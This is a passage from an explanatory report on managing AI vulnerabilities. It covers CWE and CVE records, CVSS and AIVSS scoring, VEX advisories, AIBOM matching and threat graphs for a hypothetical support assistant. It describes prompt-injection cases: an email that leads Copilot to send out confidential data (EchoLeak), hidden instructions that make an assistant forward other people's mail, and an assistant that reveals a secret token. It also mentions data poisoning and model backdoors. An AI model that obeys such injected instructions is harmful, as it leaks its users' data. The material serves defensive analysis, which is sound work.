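In another example, an assistant that tells jokes has a secret token in its instructions and reveals it to anyone who asks. CWE's first fix adds an instruction to refuse, which the entry describes as significantly reducing the risk. That instruction probably won't stop an attacker who rephrases the question. The entry also suggests keeping the secret out of the prompt altogether, which is much better.

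The remaining 13 weaknesses in view 1448 also occur in ordinary software. They include deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502), which can let a malicious model file run code, and missing authorization (CWE-862). They also include CWE-250, which describes software that runs with more privileges than it needs. CWE now lists OWASP's term "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250, so the support assistant's permission to forward mail without asking anyone falls under this weakness.

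View 1448 and its groups don't work as labels for "AI flaws". The view omits CWE-89, SQL injection, so a company that used it to filter the vulnerability records for its AI systems would miss the LiteLLM flaw that attackers exploited in April 2026. CWE intends the view for navigation and education, and CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* forbids analysts to assign the group's own number to a vulnerability.

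CWE released version 5.0 on October 28, 2026. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) reports 16 additions, three deprecations and a new total of 956 weaknesses. Those changes would bring the total to 957, so one of the published figures seems to be off by one. The AI-specific group still has four members, since CWE's entry-by-entry comparison of the two versions shows no change in that group's relationships. The general software group's relationships did change, so the figure of 17 applies to version 4.20 and may no longer hold. Most of the work in 5.0 went into a new structure for the entries.

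### Does AI need its own records?

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues for a global database devoted to AI vulnerabilities. It argues that CVE, CWE and NVD were built for static flaws in code and cannot record problems that come from training data or a model's behaviour. Keller similarly complains that the industry has no internationally accepted standard for what an AI vulnerability is, so reporting and repair are inconsistent. Keller's employer, Zafran, sells vulnerability management software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the examples of Triton and ChatGPT do show the inconsistency.

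AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database), an existing attempt at a separate record, accepts flaws that CVE wouldn't and sorts them by effect into security, ethics and performance. Security includes data poisoning, compromised supply chains and ways around a model's restrictions. Ethics includes bias and misinformation, and performance includes poor robustness, privacy and safety. AVID also distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a general kind of failure in a system, from a report, which documents one example with evidence. That distinction suits models, since a pattern of bias measured across a thousand answers is stronger evidence than one biased answer.

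The support assistant's poorer service to people with imperfect English could have an AVID entry under ethics. But AVID has few entries, so a company that finds no entry for its model learns almost nothing about the model.

The argument against a separate system for AI flaws is that most known ones don't need it. In its notes on view 1448, CWE writes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses common to most kinds of software. CWE defines a weakness by potentially insecure behaviour, whether caused by code, design, configuration or data, so its definition doesn't in principle exclude a model's learned behaviour. NVIDIA argues that an identifier for something every model does, such as responding to hostile prompts, would repeat a general warning without helping anyone work out what to fix.

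*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) separates the two kinds of case. It uses a group of AI agents to classify CVE records from 2021 to 2025 as non-AI, AI supply chain or adversarial AI, with one agent proposing a classification and another criticising it. The SQL injection in LiteLLM would presumably count as a supply chain flaw, and the prompt injection in GitLab as adversarial. People arguing about whether CVE can handle "AI vulnerabilities" can't settle the question if one side means supply chain flaws and the other means adversarial ones.

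The 2024 argument was too sweeping, because the CVE list now contains records of prompt injection with affected versions and fixes. Moving such flaws to a separate database would hurt defenders, whose scanning software already reads CVE. The argument is much stronger for bias, for behaviour that appears only as a pattern, and for models that no vendor will repair. Those flaws need records that can include test results and don't require a patch. AVID's format is suitable, but AVID would need many more contributors, and its entries would have to link to CVE wherever both cover the same problem.

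### How CVSS scores a prompt injection

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Companies use it to decide which flaws to repair first, and many set deadlines by its labels, such as "high" (7.0 to 8.9) and "critical" (9.0 or more). The score reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much harm that would do, but not how likely an attack is.

CVE-2025-32711, which its discoverers named EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. As in Zenity's exercise, an outsider could send an email that Copilot would later retrieve, but in this case instructions in the email could make Copilot send out confidential information. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), while NVD scored it 7.5 (high).

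In CVSS version 3.1, both scores start from the same measure of how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV is the attack vector, AC is the attack's complexity, PR is the privileges the attacker needs, and UI is whether another person has to take part. Microsoft and NVD both rated the attack as working over a network (0.85), with low complexity (0.77), no privileges needed (0.85), and no user interaction (0.85). Exploitability is therefore about 3.89.

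The harm comes from the losses of confidentiality C, integrity I and availability A:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

A high loss counts as 0.56, a low loss as 0.22 and no loss as 0. NVD found a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability, so ISS is 0.56. It also judged that the harm stayed within the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls an unchanged scope. The impact is then 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding 3.89 gives 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

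Microsoft added a low loss of integrity, which raises ISS to about 0.657, and judged that the harm spread to other components. For a changed scope the formula is

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

which gives about 4.72. The score is 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89), or 9.3 after rounding.

Changing only the scope would raise NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the low loss of integrity accounts for the rest of the difference from Microsoft's score. It isn't obvious how to judge scope for an AI assistant. Copilot has permission to read an employee's mail and documents, so a scorer could treat them all as one system under one authority, or could place the flaw in Copilot and the harm in the documents. Microsoft's reading seems closer to what a customer would care about, since the confidential files weren't Copilot's own.

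Both scorers may also have rated the flaw too high by treating it as needing no user interaction. Nobody has to click anything, but an employee has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email. If that counted as user interaction, Microsoft's score would fall to 8.2, below the critical threshold.

The records for other prompt injections have much lower scores.

| Record | Product | What an attacker could do | Score | Scored by |
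|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Extract confidential information | 9.3 / 7.5 | Microsoft / NVD |
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab | Extract a private task | 6.4 | GitLab |
| CVE-2025-10875 | Salesforce's MuleSoft Anypoint Code Builder | Inject code | 6.5 | CISA |
| CVE-2025-64318 | Salesforce's MuleSoft Anypoint Code Builder | Change configuration files | 5.3 | CISA |
| CVE-2025-36730 | Windsurf | Give instructions through a file name | 4.6 | Tenable |

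Tenable, a security firm, used CVSS version 4.0, which has a different formula, so its 4.6 isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

Some of these scores are hard to reconcile with their records. The description of the GitLab flaw mentions only the extraction of information, but the score includes a high loss of integrity, without which it would be 4.8. GitLab may know of a further effect, because the technical reports behind the record aren't open to everyone. For CVE-2025-10875, CISA's score assumes low losses of confidentiality and integrity, but its separate assessment in the same record, as GCVE reproduces it, rates the technical impact as "total", which in CISA's scheme means full control of the software or disclosure of everything on the system. A team that sorts by score would therefore get to this flaw later than one that sorts by technical impact.

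Flaws in language models are hard to score with CVSS because their severity depends on how the model is used. CWE describes the consequences of prompt injection as "entirely contextual". The same mistake can produce a rude answer in one product and let an attacker run code in another. A library's maintainers have to choose one base score without knowing which tools its users will connect. CVSS lets a company adjust the score for its own environment, and for an assistant that can send email, the adjustment may matter more than the base score.

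Attack complexity also has just two values, low and high, although a hostile prompt may work only some of the time. If an injection succeeds in only 5 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 60 emails still has a 95 per cent chance that at least one will work.

### AIVSS and CORTEX

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to account for what an agent can do. Version 0.5, which OWASP released in 2025 as a work in progress, combines the CVSS base score with an Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

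AIVSS = ((CVSS + AARS) / 2) × ThM

ThM is a threat multiplier of at most 1 that depends on how far exploitation has progressed. To calculate AARS, an assessor scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten properties and adds up the scores. The properties include the agent's autonomy, its use of tools and memory, its interactions with other agents, how unpredictable it is, and whether it can modify itself.

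The support assistant might get 1 for autonomy, tools and unpredictability, 0.5 for memory, planning, awareness of context and opacity, and 0 for the other three, giving it an AARS of 5. If it had a flaw like EchoLeak, which Microsoft gave a CVSS score of 9.3, and the multiplier were 1, the result would be (9.3 + 5) / 2 = 7.15, so counting the agentic features would lower the severity from critical to high.

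This happens whenever AARS is below the CVSS score, because the formula averages the two. An assistant that can send email is surely at least as dangerous to its owner as the same software without that ability, so a method meant to show how autonomy increases risk shouldn't give it a lower score. Averaging also halves the difference between the scores of any two flaws in the same agent. CVSS scores of 9.3 and 4.7 become 7.15 and 4.85, which makes it harder to decide which flaw to fix first. Adding a fraction of AARS to the CVSS score, up to a limit of 10, would avoid both problems.

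Little evidence supports the weights in AIVSS. It gives self-modification the same weight as tool use, which appears to be a judgement by its designers. A convincing test would use real agent flaws to check whether AIVSS predicts the harm, or experienced responders' priorities, better than CVSS does.

CORTEX, which academic researchers proposed in 2025, scores the risk of a whole AI system in its setting. Its name stands for Composite Overlay for Risk Tiering and Exposure. Its starting point is the familiar formula

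Risk = Likelihood × Impact

with an adjustment for how much the people affected value different outcomes. It then adds layers for legal and governance requirements, for technical exposure such as drift and hostile inputs, and for the place where the system is in use. A final step combines the results with Bayesian methods, which update an estimate as evidence comes in, and runs many random simulations to show how bad a rare outcome could be.

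CORTEX starts from better empirical evidence than AIVSS. It groups failures from more than 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database into 29 types of vulnerability. The incidents support the choice of types, but they don't validate the final score, which depends on many weights that the incidents don't determine. Likelihoods based on that database would also be too low for backdoors that nobody has triggered.

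A security team choosing which flaw to repair that day needs a method as quick as CVSS, and CORTEX is far too elaborate. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI system has time for a fuller assessment. For the support assistant, the company would probably do best to use the CVSS score and note beside it which tools the flaw could reach. This keeps the information AIVSS is meant to add without obscuring it in an average.

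### How good are the records in 2026?

All of this depends on records that are true and complete, and their number has grown faster than almost anyone predicted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 records for 2025. It cites two forecasts for 2026, one of about 50,000 from FIRST, an association of incident response teams, and a higher one of 70,135 from the analyst Jerry Gamblin. The 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), which cites the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which has become very good at finding flaws in all kinds of software.

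More records can be a good sign, because a flaw that AI finds and a vendor repairs is one fewer for attackers. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. But people still have to check reports, write records and answer questions about them. In a poll at the CVE Program's online forum about AI on July 30, 2026, 49 per cent of participants worked on receiving and validating reports and 44 per cent on assigning identifiers or publishing records. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) reports that participants' workloads had increased sharply. The poll can't measure the whole field, because people under pressure are more likely to attend such an event, but it does cover people whose checks the records rely on.

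Some records describe flaws that don't exist. The security firm JFrog found that 54 of 55 CVE records from one repository were invented. JFrog was looking at one suspicious source, so the result can't be extended to the whole CVE list, but it does show that dozens of false records can get through. A defender who finds one in a scan may spend hours looking for a patch, or switch off a useful component for no reason. Software that matches version numbers automatically can't distinguish a false record from a genuine one.

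Genuine records can be wrong in smaller ways. Salesforce's record for CVE-2025-64318, the configuration flaw in Anypoint Code Builder, lists every version before 1.12.1 as vulnerable in its description and main version field. But the section that uses CPE names, which some scanners read, stops at 1.11.6. A company running version 1.12.0 could therefore get a warning from one scanner and none from another.

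The weakness field is also unreliable. A CWE podcast in May 2026 discussed analysts' habit of choosing entries that are too broad or that CWE discourages. This matters because CWE uses these labels to work out which mistakes are the most dangerous. For AI flaws, the official advice points to both CWE-77 and CWE-1427, so any count of prompt injections by CWE number will probably be too low.

The CVE Program is trying to bring the companies behind the surge into the process. Under its pilot rules, researchers who use frontier AI and assign identifiers should judge whether a flaw matters in realistic installations. They shouldn't assign an identifier if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in a setup that is unsupported or has no real security relevance. They should also help remove duplicates and pace disclosures so that others can keep up. The rules may improve the average record without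 reducing the number of records by much, because the CVE Program also wants an identifier for every publicly disclosed flaw that meets its criteria, however minor.

GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) describes a standard way to mark vulnerability records that someone created, extended or analysed with AI. The mark would help readers decide which records to check first. However, they can't use it to tell a careful AI-assisted record from an invented one, and a person who submits false reports has no reason to add it.

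Defenders have long relied on NVD to supply what CVE records lack, such as severity scores, weakness types and product names. NIST has issued a request for information on NVD, so the database's role may change. Until it is clear what NVD will keep providing, the support assistant's company should compare any important record with the vendor's own advisory, which would also have been faster for the LiteLLM flaw.

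## How are components, vulnerabilities and attack techniques linked?

The company that runs the support assistant can list the assistant's components, look up public records of vulnerabilities and read catalogues of attack techniques, but these sources are much more useful when they are linked. When a vulnerability in LiteLLM becomes public, the security team should be able to use the record to find the servers that run an affected version, then find out what an attacker could do and how to stop it. The team should also be able to start from a newly described technique and find the components it threatens.

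### The links as a graph

A graph is a convenient way to store these links. Its nodes are things such as components and vulnerabilities, and each edge connects two nodes and is labeled with the relation between them.

| From | Relation | To | Who supplies the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | has | Version | The company, in its inventory |
| Vulnerability | affects | Version | The author of the CVE record; NVD sometimes adds product names |
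| Vulnerability | results from | Weakness | The author of the CVE record, or NVD, as a CWE number |
| Weakness | makes possible | Technique | MITRE for some pairs, through CAPEC; an analyst for the rest |
| Vulnerability | allows | Technique | Usually an analyst |
| Mitigation | counters | Technique | MITRE, in ATLAS and ATT&CK |

Published links connect the LiteLLM flaw to an attack pattern, but not to an ATT&CK technique. If the inventory lists LiteLLM version 1.82.0, a program can tell that this copy is vulnerable because the version falls within the range in the CVE record. The weakness is CWE-89, which MITRE links to the attack pattern CAPEC-66. An analyst then has to decide that the attack also fits ATT&CK's technique for exploiting an internet-facing application. ATT&CK lists mitigations for that technique, such as updating the software and isolating exposed servers.

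MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has mapped some known exploited vulnerabilities to ATT&CK techniques, so analysts don't have to map that small share of records themselves. ATLAS has no field for CVE or CWE, so links to its techniques nearly always depend on someone's judgement. MITRE publishes ATT&CK in STIX, a machine-readable format for threat intelligence, so a program can easily follow the links that exist.

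One weakness can serve several techniques. For example, an attacker can use SQL injection to get a first foothold, steal stored credentials or change data. The graph therefore links each weakness to a list of possible techniques, and the analyst has to judge which ones the component's position allows. If a database accepts connections only from one internal server, an outsider can't attack it directly, but an intruder who already controls that server can.

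### VEX statements and CSAF advisories

Even when a component matches a known vulnerability, an attacker may be unable to use the flaw because the product never runs the vulnerable code. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95 per cent of the vulnerabilities in components listed in an SBOM are not exploitable in the finished product. By that estimate, customers who investigated every match would spend most of their effort on flaws that can't be exploited.

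VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) dates from 2021 and lets a supplier publish its own assessment in a form that programs can read. A VEX statement names a product, a vulnerability and one of four statuses:

- "Not affected" means that the customer doesn't need to do anything about this vulnerability. The supplier should give a reason, for example that the product never runs the vulnerable code.
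- "Affected" means that the customer should act, and the supplier should explain how.
- "Fixed" means that this version of the product contains a repair.
- "Under investigation" means that the supplier doesn't know yet.

CSAF (Common Security Advisory Framework) is a standard format for complete security advisories. VEX is one of its profiles, which are sets of required fields. A CSAF file can describe the advisory, list the products and versions it concerns, and give each product's status for each vulnerability. CSAF 2.0 became an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153, in 2025. Suppliers can also write VEX statements in other formats, including CycloneDX.

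In the shortened CSAF example below, the supplier of a chat application explains why a flaw in an image library doesn't affect the application. The product and CVE number are invented.

```json
{
  "vulnerabilities": [
    {
      "cve": "CVE-2026-00001",
      "product_status": {
        "known_not_affected": ["CHATAPP-2.4"]
      },
      "flags": [
        {
          "label": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
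          "product_ids": ["CHATAPP-2.4"]
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The customer's software can read this and take the flaw off the list of things to investigate, but it can't check whether the supplier is right. A signature on the file would confirm who made the claim. If the flaw is serious enough to justify testing, the customer can use the reason code to work out what to test. According to Radanliev and colleagues, VEX also can't describe a vulnerability that has no identifier yet.

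### One join, with invented numbers

Suppose the support assistant's inventory lists 240 components, and the company wants to know which attack techniques their flaws allow. All the counts in this example are invented.

| Stage | Count | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the inventory | 240 | 228 software packages and 12 AI-specific parts, such as the model, prompt templates and tools |
| Components with usable identifiers | 210 | 30 have no identifier that a vulnerability database also uses |
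| Vulnerabilities matched | 64 | They occur in 37 components |
| Vulnerabilities left after VEX statements | 17 | Suppliers mark 41 as not affected and 6 as fixed |
| Vulnerabilities with a technique attached | 13 | They lead to 5 different techniques |

The 30 components that drop out at the second stage include all 12 AI-specific parts. The model file has a package URL, but it points to a hobbyist's compressed copy that no vulnerability record mentions. The other 18 components are packages that an engineer installed by hand or that a supplier changed and renamed.

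The six "fixed" matches occur because operating-system suppliers often repair an old version of a library without changing its main version number. A program that compares only those numbers will report a flaw that the supplier has already removed.

Of the 17 remaining vulnerabilities, suppliers confirm that five affect their products and are still investigating four. The other eight have no VEX statement, so the company has to treat them as open. Published mappings link three of the 17 to attack techniques. An analyst reads the other 14 records and assigns techniques to ten, but the descriptions in the remaining four are too vague to match to a technique.

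A false match wastes an analyst's time, but someone will probably notice it. A wrong "not affected" statement removes a real vulnerability from the list, and it may go unexamined until an attacker exploits it. The company should therefore keep all 64 matches on file, with the reason for setting each one aside.

### How reliable is the matching?

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) is the best-documented test of this join for AI inventories. It presents an AIBOM designed for trusted research environments, which are secure systems where approved researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. Small programs list the software before an analysis starts, track what the analysis loads as it runs and record the results afterwards. They then look up each component in NVD and in OSV,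 a database of flaws in open-source packages.

The test covered 17 data-science workflows with 6,520 components and found 181 different vulnerabilities. The matching had a precision of 96.2 per cent and a recall of 91.4 per cent. The time analysts spent on each check fell from 110 minutes to 41.

Radanliev and colleagues compared their system with two existing scanners, OWASP's Dependency-Track and Google's OSV-Scanner, but they don't give the scanners' scores or explain how they decided which matches were correct. If they used the scanners' results to decide, the recall figure would leave out any flaw that all the tools missed.

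The explanation for the missed matches is more useful than the scores. Some components load other software that no package list mentions. Version numbers mean different things in different collections, especially in older Debian-based containers. A container holds a program and the system files it needs. Containers also inherit components from the base image their developers started with, and these may not appear in the application's own list.

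Radanliev and colleagues propose relying more on hashes than on names and versions. But CVE records identify vulnerable software by product and version, so somebody would first have to publish the hashes of all the vulnerable files. Even then, a company with a slightly different build would find no match.

A small difference in naming can make a join fail. Their published template, for example, gives the model's component type as "ai-model", whereas CycloneDX uses "machine-learning-model". Their validation script accepts any text in that field, so it wouldn't catch the difference. A program that searched a collection of inventories for CycloneDX's term would miss every model listed as "ai-model".

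The test also provides little evidence about AI components themselves. The 181 vulnerabilities were in software packages, and Radanliev and colleagues report no match to a model, a dataset or a prompt. Their results support using an AIBOM to find flaws in the ordinary software around a model, where most of the recorded flaws are.

### Can an attacker use the flaw here?

Petar Radanliev, Omar Santos, Carsten Maple and Kay Atefi wrote both this paper and the one on automated advisories. Both papers report precision of around 96 per cent and recall of around 92 per cent, but neither is independent confirmation of the other, because they measure different things and come from the same team.

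In the advisory paper, Radanliev and colleagues try to write VEX statements automatically for AI systems that use tools. Their system calls a vulnerability "affected" only if three conditions hold:

Affected = present AND active AND permitted

A vulnerable component counts as "affected" only if it is in the inventory, the system uses it while running, and the security settings allow whatever the attack needs. Suppose one of the support assistant's tools uses a library for web requests with a flaw that an attacker can exploit only through an outgoing connection. If the server's network rules block all outgoing connections, the system records the library as "not affected" and gives the rule as the reason. If the tool regularly contacts other websites, the same version of the library counts as "affected".

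The test inventory had about 10,000 component entries. About 62 per cent came from real containers and public inventories, and the researchers generated the rest. Matching the entries to 3,842 CVEs produced 6,120 cases, of which 41 per cent were "affected". Simple matching had 71 per cent precision and 88 per cent recall, while the full system reached 96 per cent precision and 92 per cent recall. Including models, prompts and tools changed the result in 31 per cent of the AI-specific cases.

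These scores don't measure how often the system is right about real attacks, because the correct answers came from the system's own rules. Radanliev and colleagues labelled each case by applying the three conditions, then trained two standard machine-learning methods to predict those labels from the same observations. The most useful predictors were outgoing connections, tool use and privileges, which are the same features the rules use. The researchers acknowledge this and claim only that the results are evidence that the approach is feasible and consistent.

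A panel of 12 specialists provided a partial outside check by reviewing 250 advisories, and its members agreed well with one another (Cohen's kappa was 0.81). Reviewers also found the alerts the system ranked highest more useful than the low-ranked ones in 86 per cent of sampled cases. But Radanliev and colleagues don't report how many of the 250 classifications the panel considered correct, and some panel members came from Oxford and Cisco, where two of the authors work.

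Even if the scores were accurate, precision would be lower on a typical inventory. A precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 92 per cent, with 41 per cent of cases affected, imply that the system wrongly flags about 2.7 per cent of harmless cases. If only 5 per cent of matches were exploitable, as in the estimate that Radanliev and colleagues cite, 1,000 matches would include 50 real problems and 950 harmless ones. The system would find 46 of the real problems and raise about 25 false alarms, so its precision would fall to roughly 65 per cent. Investigating the roughly 71 flagged matches would still be far better than investigating all 1,000.

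Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The precision and recall of the two methods imply that the new system cut false alarms by about 89 per cent, but Radanliev and colleagues report reductions of 37 to 42 per cent. They also report identical precision, recall and F1 scores for two approaches, one based on language models and the other on the machine-learning methods described above.

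The biggest practical problem is that the rules tend towards "not affected" when evidence is missing. This is the riskier choice for a defender, because a gap in the logs becomes a reason to ignore a flaw, though Radanliev and colleagues call it conservative. VEX has a suitable status for these cases, "under investigation", but their system uses only the other three.

When an assistant takes instructions in ordinary language, its past behaviour is also weak evidence of what an attacker can make it do. If the support assistant never called one of its tools during a week of normal use, the system would treat a flaw in that tool as inactive, but a hostile email could make the assistant call the tool the next day. Radanliev and colleagues list untriggered attack paths as a limitation. A network rule that blocks outgoing connections is much better evidence than a log that shows none, so a VEX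 statement should make clear which of the two it relies on.

They also ran the process 100 times under identical conditions and got the same advisory every time. This consistency makes the statements easy to audit, but a wrong rule would produce the same wrong answer on every run. Each statement holds only for the settings in place when the system wrote it. If an engineer later opens the network for a new tool, someone has to withdraw every "not affected" statement that depended on the old network settings.

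### Linking vulnerabilities to techniques by their wording

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (December 2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues tried to automate the linking that usually needs an analyst. The study maps threats to the stages of a model's lifecycle, to model types and to software tools.

They collected 93 threats, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. For the papers, they randomly sampled 300 of 4,820 search results and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify techniques, vulnerabilities and life-cycle stages. They also searched the issue pages of popular machine-learning projects on GitHub, where users report problems, and found 834 valid CVE identifiers.

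The graph they built from this and other public data connects vulnerabilities, products, GitHub issues and techniques. Some edges are easy to check. A vulnerability affects a product if NVD's record lists that product, for example. The edge from a vulnerability to a technique depends on how similar their descriptions are. In its simplest form, the measure they used is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

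where A and B are the sets of words in the two descriptions. It divides the number of words they share by the number of different words in both together. Foundjem and colleagues gave rare words more weight and added an edge when the result was above 0.15.

That threshold is low. If every word counted equally and each description had 20 different words, six shared words would be enough, because six of the 34 distinct words is about 0.18. Foundjem and colleagues label the edge "same exploit mechanism", but two texts can share "attacker", "model", "remote", "input", "data" and "server" while describing different attacks. Foundjem and colleagues don't report having experts check a sample of these edges, although defenders need this link most.

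Their descriptions of CVE-2024-3099 show why such a check is necessary. In one place they describe it as a flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing models, that lets two models have the same name. Elsewhere they use the same number for an attack on the way servers separate web requests, and for a method of fooling a filter by swapping synonyms. Each description would lead to a different attack technique and repair.

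GPT-4o's checks were unreliable in a similar way. When a simpler model had low confidence in its label for a CVE, GPT-4o reviewed the label, which raised the average F1 score on 200 hand-labelled cases from 0.71 to 0.87. But in the worked example, GPT-4o confirmed its choice by stating that technique "IMP-T1645" exists in ATLAS, where identifiers begin with "AML". Foundjem and colleagues also list prompt injection as DIS-T1525, while ATLAS lists it as AML.T0051, so a program could not match their results to ATLAS by identifier.

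Some of the study's totals also don't match their breakdowns. Foundjem and colleagues report 57,812 nodes in the graph, but the seven node types they list add up to 45,278. They report 854 code repositories in the abstract, but in the text they list 845 from GitHub and 11 from a Python database, which add up to 856.

With those cautions, the results for tools are the most useful to a defender. Of 91 affected products, 18 accounted for 673 of the 834 vulnerabilities, or about 81 per cent. Google's machine-learning framework TensorFlow had the most occurrences, 184, followed by the Linux kernel with 45 and the text editor Vim with 38. So even in machine-learning projects, many of the flaws that people discuss are in ordinary software. A company can address much of the problem by keeping a few products up to date. But a CVE number on an issue page doesn't prove that the project was vulnerable,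 since someone may have mentioned it only to ask about it.

The findings on models and life-cycle stages are less certain. Transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, were the most frequent target, with 16 occurrences. Convolutional networks, which are used for image recognition, came second with 12. These counts partly reflect which models researchers like to study. The stages that attackers' tactics affected most were testing, inference (the use of a finished model) and training. Foundjem and colleagues identified these stages by searching ATLAS's descriptions for words such as "trained", so the ranking depends on MITRE's wording.

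Foundjem and colleagues also trained a graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections in a graph, to predict how severe each threat is. They present the correlation of 0.63 between its ranking and CVSS scores as external validation. But the network's input included CVSS data, and it was trained to predict a score calculated from CVSS. The published formula gives the exact CVSS score from the same input. On 15 threats not used in training, the correlation was 0.61, but with so few cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

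A two-week trial in a security operations centre gives better evidence that the ranking is useful. Sixteen analysts handled 412 incidents, which the system sorted into three queues by predicted severity. The average time before someone acted fell from 37 minutes to 28, with no significant change in false alarms. The trial did not examine whether the links to attack techniques were correct.

### Threats that have no record

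Now suppose the support assistant receives the email with hidden instructions to forward other people's mail. The vulnerability database has records for the orchestration library, but none concerns hidden instructions, and it has no records for the company's own prompt template or email tool. The join returns nothing for this threat, just as it would for a safe system.

The graph needs another kind of edge, linking each type of component to the techniques that can work against it. Better identifiers wouldn't help, because there is no record to find. Each of these edges should also carry a condition that the team can check, because many techniques apply to nearly every AI system.

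| Component | Type | Condition to check | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Combines instructions with outside text | Text from strangers reaches the prompt | Indirect prompt injection |
| Email tool | Sends data out | The assistant can use it without approval | Theft of data through an agent's tool |
| Search index | Supplies facts to the model | Any employee can add a document | Data poisoning |
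| Model file | Comes from outside the company | Nobody has verified the uploader | Backdoor in a model |

A link from a component type only shows the team what to test, unlike a CVE match. If a report mixes the two, a few confirmed flaws may be hard to find among dozens of possibilities. The team should list them separately and move a possibility to the confirmed list when a test confirms it.

Designers used threat modelling to link components to threats before the recent work on AI inventories. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system and how, ideally before anyone builds it. In its asset-centred form, the team starts from the things worth protecting. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates part of this process for AI. With earlier methods, analysts matched threats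 to components by hand.

The process has seven steps:

1. The team names the system's purpose, its most important asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. It draws the system, using a library of 72 symbols for AI assets. Each symbol carries a label that a program can read.
3. The tool collects the assets from the drawing.
4. It looks up threats for each asset in a graph built from three catalogues: ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange, and a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.
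5. The team decides which of the suggested threats apply.
6. The tool suggests measures against them, based on the stage of the life cycle.
7. If the team wants a financial estimate, experts give the best and worst cases for how often each threat occurs and what it costs, and the tool simulates 100,000 outcomes.

von der Assen and colleagues want the drawing to cover the whole life cycle, even when a company uses someone else's trained model. The support assistant's team would therefore draw the collection of training data, which happened long before the company downloaded anything. This brings up data poisoning, a threat that a search for CVE records would miss.

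To test the tool, von der Assen and colleagues asked participants to re-create a threat model that security and data-science experts had made for a healthcare platform. The experts then assessed the participants' versions. A separate case study covered a language-model application for a law firm. Participants found the tool easy to use, and the researchers conclude that it helps people identify threats. They acknowledge that they can't prove the experts' model was complete. Since the same experts made that model and judged the participants' versions, a threat they had missed could easily go unnoticed.

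ThreatFinderAI finds possible attacks on a design, but it doesn't check whether the LiteLLM version on a server has a known flaw. Later researchers have focused more on existing software. Foundjem and colleagues added vulnerability records and affected products to a threat graph. Radanliev and colleagues added observations of a running system, but their advisories don't include ATLAS techniques. A company that wants both kinds of link still has to combine the methods itself.

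An AIBOM could replace much of the drawing, since it already lists the components and their types, but the types are too broad. CycloneDX can identify a component as a machine-learning model, but the type alone doesn't show whether an application can send email or whether it needs approval to do so. Bhardwaj's proposed skill inventory comes closer because it records each skill's access. With similar fields for every tool, a program could automatically apply the conditions in the table above and repeat the check whenever a permission changes.

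## What evidence of an attack can be shared, and how?

A threat graph shows the company what could happen to its support assistant. To learn whether an attack has already happened, the company needs traces to look for, and other victims are often the best source of them. Security teams call these traces indicators of compromise and routinely exchange them for ordinary malware. When one company finds a malicious program and publishes its hash, other companies' scanners can block the same file automatically. AI systems also contain models, datasets and prompts, and there is much less agreement about what a trace of an attack on those would look like.

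### What defenders can draw on

In March 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues at Orange Innovation Poland, part of the telecoms group Orange, reviewed the material available for AI threat intelligence but ran no experiments. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus with six phrases, such as "AI incidents" and "AI vulnerabilities", and followed up the references in the papers they found. They describe this as a systematic review but don't report how many papers the search returned or how they chose among them, so another team couldn't repeat the review.

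They divide the sources into three groups. Vulnerability-oriented sources describe weaknesses in AI systems. Most of these, including material from OWASP, ENISA and Google, are guidance. Only AVID holds records, and it displays 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports. Incident-oriented sources, mainly the AI Incident Database, record harm that has happened. Adversary-oriented sources, mainly ATLAS, describe how attackers work.

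Krawczyk and colleagues judge ATLAS and the AI Incident Database to be the most mature and reliable sources. They consider AVID promising but short of contributors, and think published lists of malicious models are reliable in some cases but cover very little. These are informed opinions, since they didn't check a sample of entries from any source against the original evidence.

ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, the two sources they trust most, are of little use to a scanner. ATLAS describes attack methods and the database describes harm, but a scanner needs something it can match, such as a hash. The review's examples of such indicators for AI models come from two security firms' reports.

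### Indicators for each component

The table lists traces that could suggest an attack on each part of the support assistant. An indicator counts as established here if security teams already publish traces of that type and look for matches.

| Component | Possible indicator | Standing |
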